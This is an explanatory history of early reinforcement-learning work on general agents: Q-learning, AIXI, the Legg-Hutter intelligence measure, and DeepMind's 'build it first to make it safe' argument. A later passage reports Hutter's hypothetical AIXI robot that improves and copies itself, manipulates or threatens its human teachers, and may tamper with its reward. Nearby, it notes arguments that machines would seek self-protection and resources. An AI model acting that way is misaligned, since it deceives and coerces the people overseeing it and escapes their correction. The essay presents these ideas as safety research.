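# Early reinforcement learning programmes for general-purpose agents and the safety concerns that grew from them

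## What reinforcement learning was in 2010 and who hoped to build general agents with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for what it does, and over many attempts, behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Nobody shows it the right move, whereas in supervised learning a person supplies labelled examples. Around 2010 a few research groups, in London, in Switzerland and Australia, and in Alberta, took up the method to build, or at least define, a general-purpose agent, meaning one learning system that could master many different tasks without being redesigned for each. Several well-known concerns in AI safety, about systems that cheat to raise their score or resist shutdown, took much of their present form around that effort, though parts of them are older.

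### The loop and its vocabulary

Reinforcement learning researchers divide the world into an agent, which is the system that chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything that responds with observations and rewards. Time runs in steps, each of which might last a fraction of a second on a robot. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and a new observation.

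*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its charger. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue it. If the robot learns to recharge in time, it does so only because a flat battery reduces its reward, not because it was instructed to.

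The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. Formally, a policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A good policy is one that earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards. For a game that ends, a plain sum will do. For a robot that runs indefinitely the sum can be infinite, so researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

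G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A single reward of 1 that arrives on the eleventh step counts for about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

An agent cannot observe its return in advance, so it uses a value function to estimate the return to expect from a situation, or from an action taken in it. The estimate for action *a* in situation *s* is usually written Q(s, a). An agent with accurate Q values can easily act well by taking the action with the highest value in each situation, but accurate values are hard to obtain.

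### Q-learning, one step at a time

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known way of getting them, in 1989. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action, filled at first with arbitrary numbers. After each step it corrects a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions available there. Each update moves the old estimate towards the target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error each update corrects.

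Suppose the old estimate is 2.0, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the best next value is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The old estimate is 1.7 below the target, and the agent adds a tenth of that gap, so the new estimate is 2.17. If the same step happened again with nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to about 2.32, and further repeats would bring it closer to 3.7.

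The target is partly a guess, because the 3 is an estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It lets the effect of a distant reward spread backwards through the table one step at a time, without the agent waiting for the end of the game. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that estimates stored in a table converge to the correct values for the best possible policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rates meet certain technical conditions.

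To keep trying everything, an agent has to take some actions that look bad. A common method is to pick the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Q-learning then learns about the policy of always taking the best-looking action while following a policy that includes random moves, which is called off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto show how this can be a drawback on a small grid with a cliff along one side. Each step has a reward of −1, while stepping over the edge brings −100 and a return to the start. With one move in ten random, a Q-learning agent learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and occasionally falls off. Sarsa, a related algorithm that learns about the policy the agent actually follows, including its random moves, settles on a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training. This difference between the algorithms also affects what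 an agent learns from interruptions, as discussed later.

### Why neural networks looked like a bad bet

A table of values doesn't work for a problem as large as a video game. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) calls the basic approach "totally impractical" there, because it estimates a value separately for each sequence of screens and actions. An agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same sequence twice, and the entry for one sequence carries no information about similar ones.

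A neural network replaces the table with a function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an observation into estimated values. The same weights serve every situation, so correcting the estimate for one also shifts the estimates for others that resemble it, including situations the agent has never seen. This is called generalisation, and an agent needs it in any world too big to explore completely. A network with many layers can also learn which features of the raw input matter. Before deep learning, people designed those features by hand, work that Li (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes as time-consuming, over-specified and incomplete.

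Shared weights can also make bootstrapped estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto reduce the problem to two situations and one weight, w. The estimated value of the first situation is w and that of the second is 2w. The only available move leads from the first to the second and gives no reward. Suppose w starts at 10, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is close to 1. The agent moves from a situation valued at 10 to one valued at 20, so the first value looks too low by about 10, and the update raises w to about 11. But w also determines the second value, which rises to about 22, so the gap between the two values grows. The next update raises w to about 12.1, and w keeps growing without limit even though the agent never receives a reward. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but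 doesn't stop it.

The runaway happens because the agent never updates its estimate from what follows the second situation. Those updates would normally pull w back down, but off-policy training can leave them out. This is why Sutton and Barto warn of a "deadly triad" of function approximation (a formula with shared weights in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy training. Instability can be avoided when only two of these are present, but Q-learning with a neural network combines all three.

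That example has no neural network, only a single weight in a linear formula, so the common suspicion of neural networks in particular was only partly fair. Experience did support it, though. Whiteson's Oxford lecture slides, *Intro to Reinforcement Learning* (2020), pair two results from the 1990s. Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore showed Q-learning failing with nonlinear approximation in 1995, and a year later Sutton succeeded with Sarsa and a linear method. Mnih and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which is that an agent's current estimates determine what data it collects next. If moving left looks best, the data come mostly from the left-hand side, but a small change in the weights can switch the preferred action and therefore the data. This feedback can leave the weights stuck at a poor solution or make them diverge.

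One famous exception was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s. It learned a value function with a small neural network by playing against itself, and it reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih and colleagues report a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead the game through many positions and smooth out the values. They also note that TD-Gammon learned on-policy, from the games it was playing, so it lacked one element of the triad. Most researchers turned to linear methods, which had better guarantees. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that people who wrote game-playing programs considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate until 2013, and that the failed master's theses of "stubborn students" seemed to confirm this view.

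In hindsight, the worry was mathematically sound but too pessimistic as a forecast. Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison teaches that each part of the triad is a matter of degree, and that engineers can reduce each one without giving it up. But Plaat still counts a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with many-layered networks, as future work.

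### A field of small problems

Reinforcement learning was a small specialism in 2010. Csaba Szepesvári of the University of Alberta set out to cover the major ideas behind its best algorithms in a short book, *Algorithms of Reinforcement Learning*. Typical test problems were balancing a pole on a cart, getting an underpowered car up a hill, or crossing a grid, and researchers commonly chose the features and settings to suit each problem.

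People in the field knew that a good result on one benchmark was weak evidence of general ability. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes a contest with six domains whose organisers had redesigned the evaluation because earlier editions had not systematically encouraged robust methods. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning is especially prone to overfitting its test environments, so that an agent earns a misleadingly high score by fitting the quirks of one test.

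Few academics spoke of general ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and in 2010 it was a fringe term in a field with a record of promising too much. AGI had a small conference series, whose third meeting took place that year in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland. It also drew some mainstream work. Hamid Maei and Richard Sutton, who was already one of the most eminent people in reinforcement learning, published a new learning algorithm in the meeting's proceedings.

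### The groups that wanted more

Marcus Hutter approached general agents mathematically. From 2000 he developed AIXI, an ideal reward-maximising agent for unknown environments that no computer can run exactly, and his doctoral student Shane Legg helped him turn the idea into a definition of machine intelligence. Hutter later moved to the Australian National University in Canberra. His group asked what the best possible agent would do in any environment, and left practical algorithms for later. Practical work lagged far behind the theory for a long time. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis from Hutter's group, presents what Aslanides believed to be the first experiments comparing agents of this family in non-trivial settings. The standard test environment was a ten-by-ten grid with one reward dispenser.

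Sutton's laboratory at the University of Alberta started from robots and data. Sutton thought that reinforcement learning could produce an agent's knowledge of the world as well as its behaviour. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes the clearest product of that idea. An ordinary value function predicts future reward, but the same algorithms can predict the future total of any other signal. If the signal is 1 for each move of a game, for instance, the total is the number of moves left. The Horde system consists of many small learners, called demons, each with its own policy to consider, signal to add up, stopping condition and value to add at the end. All of them learn at once from a single stream of experience. Since the robot can follow only one policy at a time, nearly all of this learning has to be off-policy, and the full deadly triad is present. The group dealt with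 it by using linear approximation and a new family of algorithms designed to stay stable off-policy, including the one from the Lugano proceedings.

They tried Horde on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot on three wheels, sturdy enough to drive into walls for hours. One demon learned to predict how long the robot had before it hit an obstacle. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and its predictions adjusted when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor. In a third experiment, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun about at random. After 100,000 time steps, a little under three hours, all eight had learned near-optimal behaviour. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight skills took only four times as much experience as learning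 one. The group also recorded about eight and a half hours of random driving in a pen with a bright lamp and trained one demon on the recording to seek light. When they put the robot down facing away from the lamp, it typically turned at once and drove towards it.

These are elementary skills, and they relied on features chosen by people. The Horde paper extrapolates from eight when it says the robot could have learned "thousands or millions more" in parallel, although thousands of demons did run in real time on laptops. It also concedes that it offers little on how an agent would use so many predictions. As a design for a general agent, Horde supplied the knowledge but left out most of the decision-making. It also had no overriding goal. The experimenters assigned each demon's reward, whereas Hutter's theory gives an agent one reward to maximise across its whole life.

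Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, partly for safety reasons. The company, now Google DeepMind, describes its original aim as building general AI systems by combining machine learning, neuroscience, engineering, mathematics and simulation. It used reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, a method most specialists distrusted, and tested its systems on games.

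Many of the connections between these programmes ran through Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of the few places where people worked on both neural networks and the theory of universal agents. Hutter developed AIXI there, and Legg took his doctorate there. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, two of the seven people who wrote DeepMind's 2013 Atari paper, had been Schmidhuber's doctoral students. David Silver, another of the seven, had written his doctorate under Sutton at Alberta and worked with him on the stable off-policy algorithms. The belief that learning from reward could lead to a general agent was therefore held in 2010 by a small circle of people, many of whom had taught or worked with one another, even though the three programmes were on three continents.

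## Defining intelligence as reward earned across many environments

Researchers who want to build general-purpose agents need a way to compare how general those agents are, but in the mid-2000s the field had no accepted measure. The best-known test, Alan Turing's imitation game, judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation, so it partly measures how humanlike the machine is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring the reward an agent can earn across every environment that a computer could simulate.

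### From seventy definitions to one formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. Many treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment, connect it with success at some goal, and stress adapting to new goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these features by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

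Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition leaves out some conditions found in the definitions they collected. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) argues that existing definitions are not all concerned with the same thing, and some in the collection do have different requirements. The psychologist Howard Gardner required that the problems solved or products created be valued in some culture. The inventor Ray Kurzweil required the best use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reject Kurzweil's condition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they point out, we would not call it the more intelligent of the two because its brain was smaller. They also see no need to list abilities such as reasoning and planning, since an agent without them would fail in many environments anyway. Their definition does not include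 Gardner's condition of social value.

The same paper turns the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence. π (pi) is the agent, or strictly its policy, and μ (mu) is an environment. Σ means adding up the expression's values for every computable environment. An environment is computable if a program could generate its responses, or their probabilities where chance plays a part. Legg and Hutter think this restriction excludes little, because all known laws of physics can be simulated in this sense.

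V(π, μ) is the return that agent π can expect in environment μ. The environment also sets the goal, because it determines the rewards. A chess environment, for example, might reward only a win. A fixed discount factor γ would limit how far ahead an agent had to look, to about 20 steps when γ is 0.95, and some tasks need more. Legg and Hutter therefore don't use discounting and include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

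K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list will reproduce them. The length also depends on which computer runs the program, so the definition has to specify one, called the reference machine.

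The weight 2^−K(μ) halves with every extra bit of complexity K(μ). The weights must be unequal because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

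### How much simple environments count

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a more complex one with K = 6. Their weights are 2^−3 = 0.125 and 2^−6 ≈ 0.0156. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.6 in both.

A: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.0156 × 0.1 ≈ 0.114

B: 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.0156 × 0.6 ≈ 0.084

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.6 against 0.5, but A scores higher because the simple environment counts eight times as much as the complex one. Even a score of 1.0 in the complex environment would raise B's total only to about 0.091. An agent that does badly in simple environments cannot make up for it by excelling in one complex environment.

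Legg and Hutter draw the same lesson from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, so it scores very low. A crude program scores higher if it records which actions have tended to earn a reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. Adding memory and foresight raises the score further. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none, then slide down for sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random moves, but one that looks two steps ahead learns to climb.

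The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can be easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Complex environments matter more collectively than individually because there are so many of them. People wouldn't necessarily score highly under the formula. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as a person.

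### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI, his ideal agent, so AIXI ranks highest by construction.

At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that might be its environment. It runs each one on the actions it has taken so far and keeps those that exactly reproduce its past observations and rewards. A surviving program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count more. AIXI then calculates the expected total reward of each available action up to the end of a fixed lifetime, averaging the surviving programs' predictions by weight and assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total, then repeats the process with the new observation and reward.

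If two programs survive, one of 3 bits and one of 6, their relative weights are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 5 for right. An agent that looks only one step ahead values left at 8/9, or about 0.89, and right at 5/9, or about 0.56, so it goes left. If it then receives no reward, it discards the shorter program, whose prediction was wrong, and goes right next time.

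Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line, here with some of the indices left out:

action at step k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

Each "max" is a choice by the agent, and each Σ after it is an average over what the environment might send back, up to the last step, m. The final sum runs over the programs q that fit the history. "Arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible.

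AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world and would need a teacher. Hutter remarks that without one, a robot controlled by AIXI would run out of battery. In theory it learns fast. Over its whole life, the squared errors in its predicted probabilities have an expected total of at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. For an environment of 100 bits, the limit is about 69, however long the agent lives. But this guarantee covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, a restriction that later proved important.

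### An approximation that learned small games

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical approximation. The five researchers included Hutter and David Silver, who later worked on DeepMind's Atari agent. They named their agent MC-AIXI-CTW after the two methods that replaced the parts of AIXI no computer can carry out.

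For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression technique that predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, between 32 and 96 of them in these experiments. It mixes the predictions of a very large family of tree-shaped models, giving more weight to smaller ones. For planning, they replaced the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand imagined futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead. Such a short horizon hides much of the benefit of exploring, so they also made the agent take random actions, most often early in training.

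The agent faced nine problems without being told any rules. Eight were small: three mazes or grids, two versions of a puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. With enough experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible play on all eight. It needed about 2,500 steps for one of the mazes, 500,000 for noughts and crosses and 5 million for poker. It also matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners on each problem where those learners could run.

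The harder tiger puzzle shows how much tree search helped the agent. The agent starts in a chair and must stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear where the tiger is, with 85% accuracy, only while seated. The reward is 30 for finding the gold and −100 for finding the tiger. With tree search, the agent averaged a reward of 3.97 per step. When Veness and colleagues kept the learned model but used a simpler planner that didn't build a tree, it averaged −0.97.

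The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent could detect only the walls next to it and a few clues about nearby food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes dithered in long corridors. The result is respectable for a game with about 10^60 possible states, although nobody knows how well a perfect player would do. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the method could not cope with real images or sound. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this agent could do it. DeepMind took up a similar challenge with neural networks in 2013.

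### Can anyone measure it?

Universal intelligence has the same computational problem as AIXI. No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition of intelligence from a test of it. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but the definition still specifies what statisticians' practical tests are meant to detect.

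Legg, by then at DeepMind, built a test with Joel Veness, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). They generated random programs in a programming language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so random sampling reproduces the weighting without the need to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran each environment a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

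On runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected, with MC-AIXI first, followed by two refinements of Q-learning, plain Q-learning, an agent that ignored its observations, and random play. On shorter runs MC-AIXI did not come first, apparently because its richer model of the world took longer to learn. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up just under 40% of the sampled environments, so longer, more complex programs together carried most of the weight.

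These results show that a rough version of the measure can rank simple agents sensibly. They are weaker evidence of which designs had the most potential. Q-learning scored below MC-AIXI here, yet DeepMind's Atari agent used a form of Q-learning with a neural network. It is also unclear how well such tests capture what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Legg and Veness mention another group's experiments in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Those environments had at most nine states with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspect that this lack of pattern suits algorithms better than people.

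### The choice of reference machine

A deeper objection is that the measure depends on the computer used to define program length. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of the translator. An extra 100 bits hardly matters when compressing a file of a billion bits, but K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a 100-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

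Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could alter the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike showed how badly the choice could go wrong and called their own results "entirely negative". Leike later led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

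The main construction is called a dogmatic prior. It takes any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and uses a reference machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but after a single deviation it never gives any reward again. An AIXI that uses this machine therefore starts out strongly expecting any deviation to end all reward. It could correct this mistake only by deviating, and it never does so while it expects the policy to earn a little reward.

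Leike and Hutter set a small threshold, ε. If ε is 0.01, their prior leads the agent to give the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. A deviation can then be worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent sticks to any policy from which it expects more than 0.01. As long as the agent conforms, the punishing environment produces exactly what a normal one would, so experience never changes the 99%. In a task that rewards predicting coin-like bits, such an agent could go on getting only a third of them right forever, which is worse than it would do by guessing.

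An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable, time-limited version of AIXI from taking any action at all. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter weakened the significance of this result by showing that the same is true of every other policy.

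Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are contrived, but choosing a natural one instead would require a satisfactory definition of "natural", which nobody has found. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily others could simulate them, and proved that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. This requirement also rules out less than one might hope, since with ε at 0.01, programs for an ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

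Legg and Veness offer an empirical defence. The language they used was the first and only one they tried, it gave sensible rankings, and small changes to it made little difference. They admit that this is a single data point, but it suggests that comparing ordinary agents on a stated, simple machine can be useful. It doesn't show that a single objective scale is possible, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, though it may still serve as a "gold standard".

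Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and that adding a good exploration method alleviates the problem. One such agent, designed by Tor Lattimore in Hutter's group, approaches optimal performance on average in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To do so, it has to try actions that it already rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the criterion by entering a trap, a state in which no action can improve its situation, because any behaviour there counts as optimal, however poor the outcome. Exploring enough to correct mistaken assumptions may therefore cause irreparable harm, although a more cautious agent may never correct them.

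### Success at any goal

Universal intelligence measures how well an agent earns reward, whatever the reward is for. It gives the same weight to an environment that rewards curing a disease as to an equally complex one that rewards spreading it. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent will do anything worthwhile.

Legg and Hutter intended the measure to work this way because they wanted to know how well a machine performs. Consciousness, emotion and understanding likewise count only if they affect performance. Even a gigantic table of stored answers would qualify as intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments. Separating intelligence from morality had some support in psychology. Cyril Burt, whose definition is in their collection, described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Most people would also accept that a criminal can be clever.

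However, the measure isn't entirely neutral about goals, because it assumes that the agent is trying to get the reward. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that plans just as well but seeks the lowest reward it can get. It has the lowest possible score, even though replacing each reward r with 1 − r would turn it into AIXI. A very capable agent can therefore score very low if it pursues something other than the reward.

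This separation of ability from purpose made the definition useful to safety theorists. People had worried about powerful machines with badly chosen goals long before 2007, but mostly in words rather than mathematics. AIXI gave them an agent that was by definition as capable as possible, had no aim except reward, and was precise enough to prove theorems about. The measure won an award from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Legg and Hutter assumed this separation, however, so the definition is not evidence that high intelligence can exist without good purposes in practice. Someone who thinks that very intelligent beings tend to discover what is right can accept the formula and still expect its highest scorers to behave well.

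Hutter raised the safety questions himself. He imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, rewarded partly by human teachers and partly for its own condition, such as its battery level, and asked what would happen if someone released it into society. He thought it would probably improve itself, since that would bring more reward, and copy itself if copies served its goals. It might also manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. Whether it would tamper with the reward signal as well became a separate research topic, covered in a later section. Hutter left open whether such an agent would be friendly or would "kill or enslave humans", but he argued that a complete formal description made it possible to settle such questions mathematically.

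AIXI is a more precise subject for argument than an unspecified "superintelligence", but theorems about it concern an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises reward by definition. They apply to a trained system only to the extent that it also plans ahead to maximise its reward, and no theorem about AIXI can establish that it does. Hutter described the social behaviour of such agents as "essentially unexplored terrain", and wrote that some of the questions needed rigorous investigation before anyone risked the experiment.

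## The argument for building general AI first in order to make it safe

Marcus Hutter wanted researchers to answer the hard questions about a reward-maximising machine before anyone risked building one. His former student Shane Legg came to think this order impractical, because nobody could make a general AI safe without knowing roughly how it would work. Legg expected AGI within decades, and expected somebody to build it whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems. He concluded that people who cared about safety should try to build it first. DeepMind, which Legg founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, grew partly out of this argument. The founders of OpenAI later used much the same argument against DeepMind.

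The argument has five premises: AGI is feasible within decades; someone will build it; researchers can't study its risks well until they have something concrete to study; a leader who cares about safety is in a position to be careful; and outside oversight can bind that leader. Legg had put the claims about technology in writing by 2011. The founders showed their trust in a careful leader and in oversight mostly through their actions, especially the terms on which they sold the company.

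### Where the worry and the money came from

Others had feared runaway machines before the founders did. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design machines better than itself. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

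Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, worked on that condition. He called the goal Friendly AI, a design that would stay safe for humanity however intelligent the system became. Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines with very different aims would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. Shulman (2011), writing from the Singularity Institute, argued that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which could push states into a race even if they saw good reasons to go slowly.

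DeepMind's first money came from the same circle, including some of the people most worried about AGI. The institute had awarded Legg a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars, and Hassabis presented his plans at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in August 2010. The investor Peter Thiel helped fund the institute, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's earliest backers. Elon Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to the institute.

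### Legg and Yudkowsky disagree

Yudkowsky himself had once planned to press ahead and build an AI. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he gave up that plan around 2002, when he realised how little he understood about the dangers. He wished he had followed the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Legg objected in the comments that this was a risky strategy too. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendly AI without a concrete design for AGI would probably miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A group that waited for the solution would be second to build AGI, and by then its solution might not matter. Most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. Given competitors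 like that, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not add safety to a working AGI as a module. The need for safety ruled out most designs from the start, so a team that ignored it would be developing the wrong ones. He also didn't think that being in a hurry would lower the standard a team had to meet: "You're not being graded on a curve." Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, compared last-minute safety work to knowing 100 bits of a 150-bit key and learning ten more, which is useless without the other forty.

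The disagreement depends on how much hurried safety work can achieve, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a careless project has a 5% chance of producing a safe AGI, while a careful team that takes its time has a 90% chance but only a 10% chance of finishing first. If the careful team waits, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If it hurries, its chance of finishing first rises to 50%. If hurried safety work still gives it a 40% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 22.5%, and hurrying is better. If Yudkowsky and Nesov are right that hurried safety work achieves almost nothing, the careful team's chance of success falls to 5%, as does the overall chance, and waiting is better. Legg's argument therefore holds only if partial safety measures help substantially. It also requires that the careful team's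 entry not change how its competitors behave, which the calculation assumes.

Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, accepted that it could be right to cut back on precautions to beat someone more reckless, but he worried that people would apply this reasoning in a biased way. A team can easily believe that its rivals are the reckless ones.

### Forecasts made before and after the founding

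On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes its last slide, which set out how Legg thought the world might look in the early 2020s. Desktop computers would perform about 10^15 operations a second. AI researchers would have algorithms that explained and reproduced the abilities of deep belief networks, an early type of multilayer neural network, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, but there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

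Legg's evidence was thin by later standards. He pointed to MC-AIXI, which had progressed from small games to learning draughts. He also reported that the neuroscientists he had asked expected to understand the brain's reward system well before 2020. The first public supercomputer of the speed he had in mind arrived in 2022, but the general systems of the early 2020s were large language models, which owed little to the neuroscience of reward.

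The talk also bears on whether someone else would build AGI. Wood thought it would be very hard for researchers to move effort from AGI into Friendly AI, since people were working independently in many parts of the world. He considered it reckless to count on AGI arriving late.

Hassabis had his own reasons for thinking AGI was feasible. He had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview he gave two days before his Singularity Summit talk, he said it was "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He proposed to find out which algorithms the brain uses, for instance to form an abstract concept such as a city from an image, and then to write those algorithms for ordinary computers. He rejected copying the brain neuron by neuron, which he thought was at least 50 years away.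 The published interview discusses how to build AGI but not safety, so Legg is a better source for the safety argument in those years.

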